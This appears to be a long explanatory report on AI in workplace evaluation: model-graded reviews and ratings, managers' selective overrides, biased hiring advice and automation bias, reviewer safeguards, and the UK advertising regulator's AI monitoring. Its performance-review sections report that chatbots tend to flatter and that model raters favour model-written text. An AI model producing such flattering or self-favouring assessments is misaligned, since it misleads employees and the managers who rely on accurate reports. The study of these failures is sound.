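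A model that checks reviews may also favour text written by a model. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model graded feedback that students had received from teaching assistants or a language model. Compared with human raters, it scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower and the model's feedback higher. If the same happens with performance reviews, a checker could pass a smooth draft from a chatbot and flag a manager's blunter but more useful one. Flags would then fall as more managers used chatbots, even if the reviews had become less informative.

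An employer could run its own test of a model on old reviews. The easiest thing to label would be whether a criticism comes with an example, since two readers can usually agree on that. Nobody could label from the text alone whether a criticism is fair, so the test couldn't measure how accurately the model judges fairness.

### When a model gives the rating

Some software assesses the employees themselves. Rippling, a payroll company, sells Talent Signal, a system that analyses a new employee's first 90 days of work, such as code or answers to customers. Carrier Management reports that the system labels each person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention", and that managers can agree or disagree with a thumbs up or down.

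Human managers rarely give the lowest ratings. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tests whether the same is true of a language model. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer current, in three settings with increasingly objective information.

In the first, they gave the model the names of chief executives of S&P 500 companies, one at a time, and asked which fifth of the group each belonged in for performance in 2024. By definition, about 100 of the roughly 500 executives belonged in the bottom fifth. The model put one there and about 17 in the fifth above it. When it rated five executives at a time, it put four in total in the bottom fifth.

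The prompt contained no performance data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about these people in training. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that it learned its leniency from human writers, who seldom judge leaders very harshly. The model stayed lenient despite an instruction to use all five grades equally.

For the second test, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate run of the model rated them without knowing the intended level. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", most of the worst applications received a 2 or 3 instead of a 1. The average error was about three-quarters of a grade, and it fell to about half a grade when the model rated five applications together.

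When the model rated five applications together and the instructions defined each grade as a fifth of all applications, it gave each grade about 20% of the time. IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary of the research, doesn't fit this result, because it describes the model as still hesitant to use the bottom grade. The model may have had an advantage, though, because it was rating text it had written to order.

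Comparing people in groups also carries a risk that Rilke and Sliwka's test avoided by grouping applications at random. Employers don't form teams at random, so a model that rated a strong team of five together might mark down the weakest member, even if that person was better than most of the company's employees.

The third test used work that could be scored by counting correct answers. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, and each rater saw one worker's result on a page of 10 images. The raters also knew the average worker's score, 42.5% correct, and how widely scores varied. They had to estimate the worker's score on all 100 images.

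Suppose a worker got 3 of the 10 right. Some of that is luck, so the best estimate lies between 30% and the average of 42.5%. Rilke and Sliwka's figures show that the model's ratings closely followed a simple rule:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × the percentage correct on the page.

For this worker, the rule gives about 36. Human raters also gave such a worker about 36 on average when nothing depended on the rating, though their individual ratings varied widely. When they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, they added almost 10 points, while the model added none. The model's average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without the bonus and about 13 points smaller with it.

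These large differences are a good reason to use a model, or the formula itself, when an employer has a fair count of the work and knows the usual range. Few office jobs can be measured by a count alone. A rating based on comments such as "abrasive" and "needs more presence" would be more like the test on chief executives, because the model would have only someone's impressions to work from.

Clear grades mattered even when the data were good. On the scale with labels such as "meets expectations", the model gave 56.5% of the image workers the middle grade. It spread its ratings out only when each grade stood for a fifth of the workers. Townson similarly argues that review software in general works well only if the company has already defined success in each job.

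Other models may be more or less lenient. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided extreme scores. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored assessments written by AI systems an average of 0.43 points higher than 26 human experts did, even when the models didn't know which system had written each assessment. But in *PsychAgent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 rated AI counsellors against criteria tied to evidence, and its average scores were within 0.05 points of each of the two human raters' averages. Neither study involved rating employees, so an employer would have to check its own model against ratings it trusts.

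### When managers don't want the low rating

Even an accurate low rating has no effect if managers ignore it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated an imaginary employee and could use an algorithm's score for the employee's customer relationships. About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with 42% when it recommended a low one.

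The managers who avoided low ratings seemed worried about their relationship with the employee, not about flaws in the algorithm. Something similar may explain the extra 10 points in the image test, where human raters became generous once a worker's pay depended on them.

An employer that tracks only how often managers use the algorithm's ratings would not see that they dismiss low ratings more often than high ones. Suppose the algorithm rates 500 employees high and 500 low. At the rates in the experiment, managers would use 300 of the high ratings and 210 of the low ones, or 51% overall, which could look like healthy independence. The employer has to count dismissals of high and low ratings separately to find the pattern, and Humphreys recommends watching for this kind of selective override. A separate danger is that people accept a biased recommendation too readily.

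The researchers tried two ways of giving managers more control. Some managers could adjust the final score, but they were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who couldn't change anything. Others could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback. In this group, 63% used the algorithm when its rating was low, about the same share as when its rating was high.

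Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well managers understood the score. Managers who move the weights can see what drives a score, which they can't learn by changing a 2 to a 3. Neither the time managers spent experimenting nor their sense of autonomy explained the result.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 63%. If the researchers divided the managers equally among the six combinations of high or low rating and type of control, each group had about 40 people, and a standard 95% interval would run from about 48% to 78%. Also, a manager can use the algorithm but change its weights until a poor rating looks better, in which case the employee still doesn't receive the low rating.

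The approach may also be hard to apply to language models. The algorithm in the experiment combined parts of customer feedback using weights that a manager could see and change. A language model that reads a year's worth of notes has no weights of this kind. An employer could let managers edit the written criteria in the prompt, but the managers would find it harder to see how each change affected the rating.

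### What JPMorgan leaves to managers

Carrier Management reports that managers at JPMorgan Chase may use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews, but may not use AI tools to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotions. According to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, under the bank's guidance AI is a "starting point" and employees are responsible for what they submit.

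This fits the evidence on ratings fairly well, since most of a bank manager's judgements are closer to the chief executive test than to the image test. But the manager now checks the model's draft, instead of the model flagging problems in the manager's. A manager who hasn't yet settled on a rating may read a fluent, positive draft and choose a score to match. The chatbot would then have influenced the score without breaking the rule. Carrier Management notes that chatbots tend to flatter, so a draft may also fail to deal with poor performance.

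A manager could reduce this risk by writing down what the employee did and what rating it deserves before asking a model for help with the phrasing. David Walton, an employment lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, advises employers to start with material that a person has written, rather than give a model notes and ask for a complete review.

Employees may discount a review if they doubt that it came from their boss, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg. But in a field experiment on structured evaluations with plenty of data, Qin, Jia and colleagues found that employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager (*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). LaViers (2021) cites earlier research in which employees worried that AI would judge their performance without considering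 its context. Both reactions are reasonable, because GPT-5-mini did much better with a count than with a reputation.

### Do the words in a job advertisement matter?

Job advertisements offer a more direct test of whether changing flagged words has any effect, because an employer can publish two versions and count who applies. Much of the interest in gendered wording goes back to *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011). In their experiments, students read advertisements that used either stereotypically masculine words, such as "competitive" and "dominant", or feminine ones, such as "supportive". Women found jobs less appealing when the wording was masculine. They seemed to expect not to belong there, but did not seem to doubt their skills.

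The students rated advertisements but were not looking for work. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) studied real job seekers and found that gendered wording had little practical effect on who applied.

Both results can be true. A woman may like an advertisement slightly less because it asks for a "dominant" salesperson and still apply because the pay is good and the office is near her home. The later study is more useful to an employer that wants more women to apply, because it measured applications.

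A single employer would struggle to detect a small effect. If 30% of applicants were women and new wording raised this to 33%, the employer would need about 3,800 applicants for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer that rewrites its advertisements and then sees more women apply to its next 50 vacancies can't tell whether the new wording caused the increase, especially if it also changed the salary or advertised in new places.

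Flagged words may still be worth changing if they are vague or put readers off for no reason, and an edit takes only seconds. But the number of masculine words removed is a poor measure of success. Even a detector with perfect precision will do little to change who applies if the edits hardly affect readers' decisions.

### Clean wording, unchanged rating

The same problem is more serious in performance reviews, because the review includes a rating that can affect someone's pay. Suppose the manager gives the "abrasive" employee 2 out of 5. A model flags the line, and the manager accepts the rewrite about her "direct style" but doesn't change the rating. Someone in human resources who then checks the review for biased language finds nothing. If a double standard about assertive women led to the rating, the rating still stands, but the review no longer contains the wording that was evidence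 of that double standard.

Nittle reports that managers at the company Correll and colleagues studied hesitated to criticise women openly and often cushioned criticism with light praise. But they then gave the same women lower ratings that didn't match the written reviews. A tool that softens harsh wording would make this mismatch easier to produce. The employee would read a pleasant review, receive a low rating and not know what to change.

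If the number of personality labels fell from 100 per 1,000 reviews to 20, an employer could report an 80% improvement in its language even if managers had only accepted the suggested synonyms without reconsidering their judgements. The employer would also need to know how many ratings had changed, and whether men and women with similar results now received similar ratings.

A model could instead look for reviews in which the text and the rating don't match. It would estimate a rating from the text alone and ask the manager to explain any large gap between that estimate and the actual rating. Given the leniency that Rilke and Sliwka found, the model might rarely estimate a rating below 3. It would then flag many justified ratings of 1 or 2 and few undeserved ratings of 4, which would press managers to be more generous. The employer could correct for this by comparing each estimate with the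 model's usual estimate for reviews with the same rating.

A review whose text matches its rating can still be unfair, since a manager can write a harsh review to match a harsh rating. In Stubbs's experiment in *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, supervisors wrote more or less favourable reviews depending on their incentives. The text is therefore not independent evidence about the employee, and an independent check would need other evidence, such as the employee's results or the accounts of several colleagues.

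This also affects when a flag should appear. If the manager sees it after submitting the rating, the easiest response is to change the adjective. If the form requires an example of each criticism before the rating, a manager who typed "abrasive" but can't think of an example has a reason to reconsider the rating of 2 as well as the word.

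## When reviewers follow a biased recommendation

Most employers that screen job applicants with AI leave the final decision to a person. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased AI's recommendations. Without AI advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, people also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time.

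### The hiring experiment

The team, based mainly at the University of Washington, recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the choices of 528 people. For each choice, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), with race signalled by names and student societies. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the team used those that 40 other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate, who was clearly unqualified, helped to disguise the study's purpose, and picking him suggested that a participant was not paying attention.

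The 16 jobs included eight well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper. Participants made their first choice without advice. For the next three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral advice named one white and one non-white candidate, while severely biased advice named two candidates from the same group. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models favoured white candidates. Other participants saw the same biases in reverse. The researchers did not use live advice from a model because they wanted to control the bias exactly.

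The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates. A participant who picked both white candidates and one other counts as favouring white candidates.

| Recommendation | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | even | 49% | even | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
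| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias that fits the stereotype | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe bias, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Everyone made the choice without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their later choices. The neutral advice is a useful check on this, because people still chose about equally when they saw it. The results for moderate bias are less certain than those for severe bias, since three of the eight comparisons with unbiased conditions were not statistically significant.

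The researchers discarded every choice that included the unqualified candidate, so each remaining choice left out one of four qualified men. In the 90% condition, that man was nearly always non-white, but this does not mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were white. A white candidate's chance of an interview works out at about 95% and a non-white candidate's at about 55%, compared with about 75% for both without AI advice.

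### People who doubted the advice

Participants also rated the recommendations afterwards. Even those who rated them as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI favoured non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4% when it fitted the stereotype that white people hold high-status jobs and others hold low-status ones, and by 49.3% when it ran the other way. Perhaps they recognised the familiar prejudice and discounted advice that fitted it. This analysis was exploratory, and people may not accurately remember how much weight they gave to advice.

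Real models can be biased in ways that reviewers don't expect. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to agree or disagree with statements about work, and all ten leaned towards female managers and older workers. A reviewer who watches only for prejudice against women could miss a model that favours them, although agreeing with a statement is not the same as ranking a CV.

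Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first. The evidence in the underlying paper is weaker, because the order of the tasks affected how people treated well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

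The 13% figure also combines all the types of recommendation, and it measures a shift towards choices that go against stereotypes. That shift would move people away from an AI that favours white candidates for well-paid jobs, but closer to one that favours non-white candidates. The figure is therefore not evidence that the test helps people notice a biased AI.

### Why authority was not enough

The participants had full authority to ignore the AI. They also had the CVs and some time to read them, and the analysis left out choices that failed the attention check, so this was more than nominal review. They still passed on the AI's bias, probably because no single choice looked wrong. When four candidates are equally good, any three make a reasonable shortlist, and a recommendation is an easy way to break the tie. The bias is visible only across many decisions, as with the managers who rewarded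 men but not women for "taking charge".

In Wilson's experiment, the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept a plainly bad recommendation. The choices did not affect real applicants, and most participants were not professional recruiters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. Recruiters might likewise resist bad advice somewhat better than Wilson's participants did, though the tutors were still wrong in most of these cases.

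A flag on wording is easier to check than a recommendation about a person, because the reviewer can read the sentence. When the wording is borderline, a flag could still decide the outcome in the same way. Suppose a model flags 20% of harmless messages in one dialect and 10% in another, and a reviewer accepts half the flags in each. The reviewer then changes 10% of the first group's harmless messages and 5% of the second's. Review halves the number of mistakes, but writers in the first group are still twice as likely to have a harmless message changed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that AI output also changes the labels people give to data, so the effect is not limited to choosing between candidates.

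### When a person and a model do worse than one of them alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

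The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people alone managed 55% and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, an organisation should choose reviewers who would do well without the model, such as experienced Wikipedia editors for questions of neutrality.

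The comparison with the AI alone is less useful for tone, because human judgement sets the standard there. It is also irrelevant where the law requires a person to decide. In those cases, an organisation may care more about how much better reviewers do with the AI than without it.

Few of those experiments used generative AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), followed up in *AutoAnalysis* with a study of 420 papers, all on generative AI. They found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin (0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimates may contain undetected errors.

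Some pairings of reviewer and model work well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a claim meets the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant cited material for the reviewers to check. With its help, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

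### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

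In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller problem among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Their estimates improved overall with AI, but they abandoned a correct earlier judgement for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The two studies measure different things, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' losses.

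People also reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance and lists possible reasons, including confidence in one's own ability and a belief that the system's advice is inferior. Managers who avoid an algorithm's low ratings may do so for a social reason.

Under-reliance can cause more errors than automation bias. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In 100 typical cases, a person's own judgement disagreed with the AI in about 34. The AI was right in 21 of these, but people adopted its answer in only about 7, missing about 14 correct answers. The AI was wrong in the other 13, and people followed it in about 3.

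Wilson's participants, by contrast, followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. They were choosing between equally good candidates and may have had no firm view before they saw the advice. People who have already reached an answer seem much harder to persuade, whether the advice is right or wrong.

The balance between the two errors also depends on how often the AI is right. Across the ten datasets, it was right in 77% of cases, but in the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, only 30% of the flags were right. A reviewer who trusted those flags would make hundreds of bad changes, many of which a reviewer who resisted them would avoid.

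*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so those who did seem to have missed out on good advice. Some may have rejected its correct answers, but others may never have asked it the right question.

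Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and those of other doctors. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had ignored the assessments, including the good ones.

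### Judging before seeing the flag

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a version in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. In the 34 disagreements described above, the second person would choose correctly about 21 times, compared with 17 or 18 for a person who sees the advice. The researchers calculated this by recombining decisions that people had already made, so they did not test how staff would behave under the procedure. Judging by the ten datasets, an organisation would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

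If several people already review each case, the procedure may save work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote among people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

Having a second person settle disagreements is less effective against an AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In the hiring experiment, people without advice favoured white candidates about half the time. If the AI always favoured white candidates, the first person would agree with it in about 50 of 100 choices, and the second would side with it in about 25 of the rest. The final choice would favour white candidates about 75% of the time, which is better than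 90% but still a large bias introduced by the AI.

In a simpler version, the same person judges first, then sees the AI's answer and may change their mind. This probably protects people from some wrong advice, but it may also make them too reluctant to change their first answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after allowing for whether each answer was correct.

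Reviewers also can't easily judge a draft before learning whether the model flagged it. If their queue contains only flagged drafts, they know the model flagged each one before they start reading. The organisation would have to mix in unflagged drafts and hide the marks, which would lose much of the time that flags are supposed to save. That may be worth doing for a sample, or for texts where a mistake would be serious.

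### Asking for a written reason

Requiring reviewers to give a reason for overruling a flag should make them think before they dismiss it, but it also makes accepting the flag the easier option. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) comes close to testing this. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct value.

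People who had to supply the value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, versus 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore changed the kinds of mistakes people made but had little effect on the total number.

A similar rule that made reviewers explain each flag they reject could do more harm when most flags are wrong. With the earlier 1,350 flags, reviewers would have to write 950 explanations to make every decision correctly, but could accept all the bad changes without writing any. A fairer rule would require a reason for either decision, but Beck and colleagues did not test one.

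They also offered half the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Sceptical participants were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones.

### Showing explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explaining an AI's recommendations made no significant difference to how a person and an AI working together compared with the better of the two alone. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to a larger gain for the pair over people working alone, though the studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

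A wrong explanation can mislead, too. In *AI Knows Best?*, incorrect suggestions led people into wrong decisions whether the AI gave a label, a written reason or highlighted text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The citations in the default judgment study may have worked well because they gave reviewers something to verify.

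Explanations may help only when people also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both explanations and correct answers, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Only 24 results had both, and no study compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the feedback may not have caused the difference.

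In most offices, reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. For example, nobody tells a manager who deletes "abrasive" from an appraisal whether that was the right decision. An organisation could supply some feedback by having experienced staff re-read a sample of decisions and discuss them with the reviewer.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can also check reviewers by planting errors in their queue and counting how many they catch. Because it knows the answers, it can give feedback at once. A short test gives only a rough score. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, a standard 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%.

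Which errors an employer plants matters even more. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of mistakes such as two confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. An employer that planted only typing mistakes would conclude that its reviewers were careful, even if they missed most errors that called for judgement. It should also plant correct flags that look wrong. In one of Beck's tables, 79% of people rejected a correct AI figure that only someone who knew the rules could verify.

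Planted errors can also test the model. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. A reviewer who reads only flagged passages would miss these too, so the planted errors should include some that the model doesn't flag. Litvak did not measure false positives, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

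An ordinary attention check would not have exposed the bias in the hiring experiment, because choices that passed such a check still followed the AI. An employer would need to plant matched applications, with the same qualifications but names that suggest different groups, and compare how often each group gets an interview. Under moderate bias in the experiment, white candidates for well-paid jobs had about an 88% chance of an interview, and the others had about a 63% chance. The employer would need about 45 planted applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and about 290 per group for a gap between 80% and 70%. The employer would also have to make sure no fictitious candidate took an interview from a real one.

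## Advertising rules and financial promotions

People who check advertisements usually have a written rule to apply, unlike the people in the hiring experiment, who had no rule telling them which of four equally good candidates to leave out. A British advertiser can't claim that a wine is good for the waistline, and an American stockbroker can't make exaggerated promises about returns. The UK's advertising regulator uses models to look for breaches in ads that are already running. At a US brokerage, a qualified person has to approve most promotional material before anyone outside the firm sees it, whether or not a model has flagged it.

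### From advertisement to ruling

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's independent advertising regulator, enforces codes written by its sister body, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). A briefing note from the ASA describes its Active Ad Monitoring system, which collects ads from social media, search results and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own monitoring tools and proprietary datasets. Models pick out ads that concern a particular topic or may have a particular problem. Each week, ASA specialists receive a list of these ads, with an explanation of the possible problem in each.

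The specialists decide whether to act. Often the ASA contacts the advertiser, who agrees to change or remove the ad. If the issue is complex or the breach could be serious, the ASA may investigate formally. The ASA Council, which the ASA's *Rulings on environmental issues* describes as an independent jury, then makes the final decision. An advertiser who disagrees has 21 days to ask for an independent review. According to the National Law Review's *Compliance V. Challenge* (2026), the advertiser must present new evidence or show a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process.

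Nothing in this system stops an ad from being published. The ASA's June ruling in *Adidas UK Ltd* (2026) concerns a Google ad that the ASA saw on 18 December 2025.

The ASA's AI monitoring system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*, about twice as many as in 2024. It supported 36 projects, according to the ASA's annual report. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026) links it to 68 formal rulings, 23% of all those the ASA published. The article also says the system led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads, but the annual report gives that number as the result of all the ASA's work, including resolving more than 40,000 complaints.

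These are the regulator's own figures, and they mostly measure activity. Looking at a single project helps show how well the flags work.

### Six thousand alcohol ads

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes the regulator's first attempt to have a language model check a large number of ads against a whole section of the advertising code, the one on alcohol. The system collected nearly 6,000 paid-for online ads from early 2025, including some for pubs and alcohol-free drinks. The model examined the words and images in each ad, using a prompt that contained the rules, examples from past rulings and other principles that the ASA's experts apply. The model flagged the ads that seemed more likely to break a rule and gave reasons.

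Specialists then reviewed every flagged ad and judged 101 ads likely to break the rules. These were staff assessments, not Council rulings. The ASA estimates that 96% of ads for alcoholic drinks were very likely compliant, 2% very likely non-compliant and 2% borderline, each plus or minus one percentage point.

The ASA puts the model's precision at about 40% and its recall at about 65%. It doesn't say how many ads the model flagged, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If 4% of 6,000 ads (240) had a clear or borderline problem, the model caught about 156 of them and missed about 84. At 40% precision, it would have flagged about 390 ads, 234 of them wrongly. The true numbers could be quite different, partly because the ASA assessed alcohol-free ads separately and found potential problems in about 48% of them.

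On this estimate, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the ads without problems, but most of its flags were still wrong because so few ads had problems. The model was still useful to the specialists, who read about 390 ads instead of 6,000 and found roughly two-thirds of the problems.

The same error rate would be unworkable across everything the system collects. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of 59.6 million ads, specialists would have to read more than two million false positives a year. The ASA therefore has good reason to divide the work into projects and filter for a topic first.

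### What the system misses

The ASA estimated recall by having people check a sample of the alcohol ads that the model had not flagged. This is more than most organisations do, but the ASA does not publish the size of the sample, so readers can't judge how precise the estimate is. If reviewers had found problems in 7 of 500 ads, for example, that would fit a recall of about 65%, but a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 50% to over 80%.

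No outside body appears to have published a test of the system. The ASA's estimates also cover only the ads the system collected, so they don't count ads it never captured as misses.

A low number of breaches can be hard to interpret. After the ASA ruled against five airline ads in 2023, the system monitored about 140,000 ads by air travel companies. The ASA's *Clearing the air* reports only five breaches, all by one advertiser, and concludes that the ASA can focus on other priorities. That seems reasonable for the phrases in the rulings. But the models looked for claims similar to those phrases, so they might have missed an airline that exaggerated its environmental record in a new way, and the ASA gives no recall figure for this sweep.

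The examples in the alcohol report also make the model look more accurate than it was. The ASA shows five mocked-up ads based on real ones, and the experts agreed with the model's flag on all five. Six in ten of the model's flags were wrong, so a few examples of ads it wrongly flagged would have been useful too.

### Finding a claim is easier than judging it

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026) on environmental claims gives a much higher precision, about 87%. Here the models only had to find ads that made an environmental claim, not decide whether the claim broke a rule.

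The ASA began with 7.7 million consumer ads from Google and website banners, excluding YouTube and social media. One model removed ads with no environmental theme. A language model then extracted any claim from each remaining ad. A final classification step marked each claim as absolute, such as "eco-friendly", or comparative, such as "greener". The models flagged 61,000 ads, and about three-quarters of the claims were absolute.

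Recall was about 63%. Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that about 53,000 of the flags were correct and that the models missed another 31,000 ads. The models found 93% of ads that said "plastic free" and 88% of those that said "biodegradable", but had more trouble with phrases such as "save money on energy bills", which may or may not imply an environmental benefit. The ASA notes that its own experts might not read such phrases consistently, so some of the misses may be differences of interpretation.

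Precision could also be below 87% in practice. The ASA measured it on a set of ads that people had labelled, but doesn't say how common environmental claims were in that set. Only about 1% of the 7.7 million ads contained such a claim.

Finding the ads that make relevant claims first can make the later judgement much more efficient. The ASA's *Snapshot report environmental claims in travel agent ads* covers 362,000 ads, of which only 319 made an environmental claim. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), the ASA judged 67% of these likely to break the rules (213 ads from 23 advertisers). A specialist can read all 319 ads in full and waste little time. In the alcohol project, by contrast, the model had to find the problem ads among thousands that nearly all complied with the rules.

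In the under-25s project, few flags led to a ruling. Anyone who drinks or plays a significant role in an alcohol ad must be, and look, at least 25, and gambling ads have a similar rule. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) reports that models found faces in 4,841 of about 13,000 ads and flagged people who might be under 30, which left a five-year margin for error. Specialists then judged about 1.7% of the ads with faces (roughly 80) to be clear breaches and another 7.8% to be possible breaches.

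The clear breaches came from seven alcohol advertisers and one gambling advertiser. The ASA referred one of the alcohol advertisers for formal investigation, which led to a ruling against it. The others promised to check ages properly in future.

### A true claim that broke the rules

In November 2026, the ASA ruled against an ad from the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap that offered "Carbon neutral shipping". *Who Gives A Crap?* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the company had offset the emissions from the whole journey with verified credits, plus a 10% buffer. The ASA also accepted that readers would take the claim to cover only the shipping.

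The company still lost, because the ad didn't explain that the claim depended on offsets. Under CAP's guidance, advertisers should avoid unqualified carbon neutral claims and make clear how much of a claim rests on cutting emissions and how much on paying to offset them.

The ASA banned similar claims by Grind Coffee, SportsShoes.com and ProCook. In LBC's *Ads for four brands banned over ‘misleading’ carbon neutral delivery claims*, Grind's chief of staff points out that the ASA had challenged only the company's failure to explain its claim in the ad, not its ability to support the claim.

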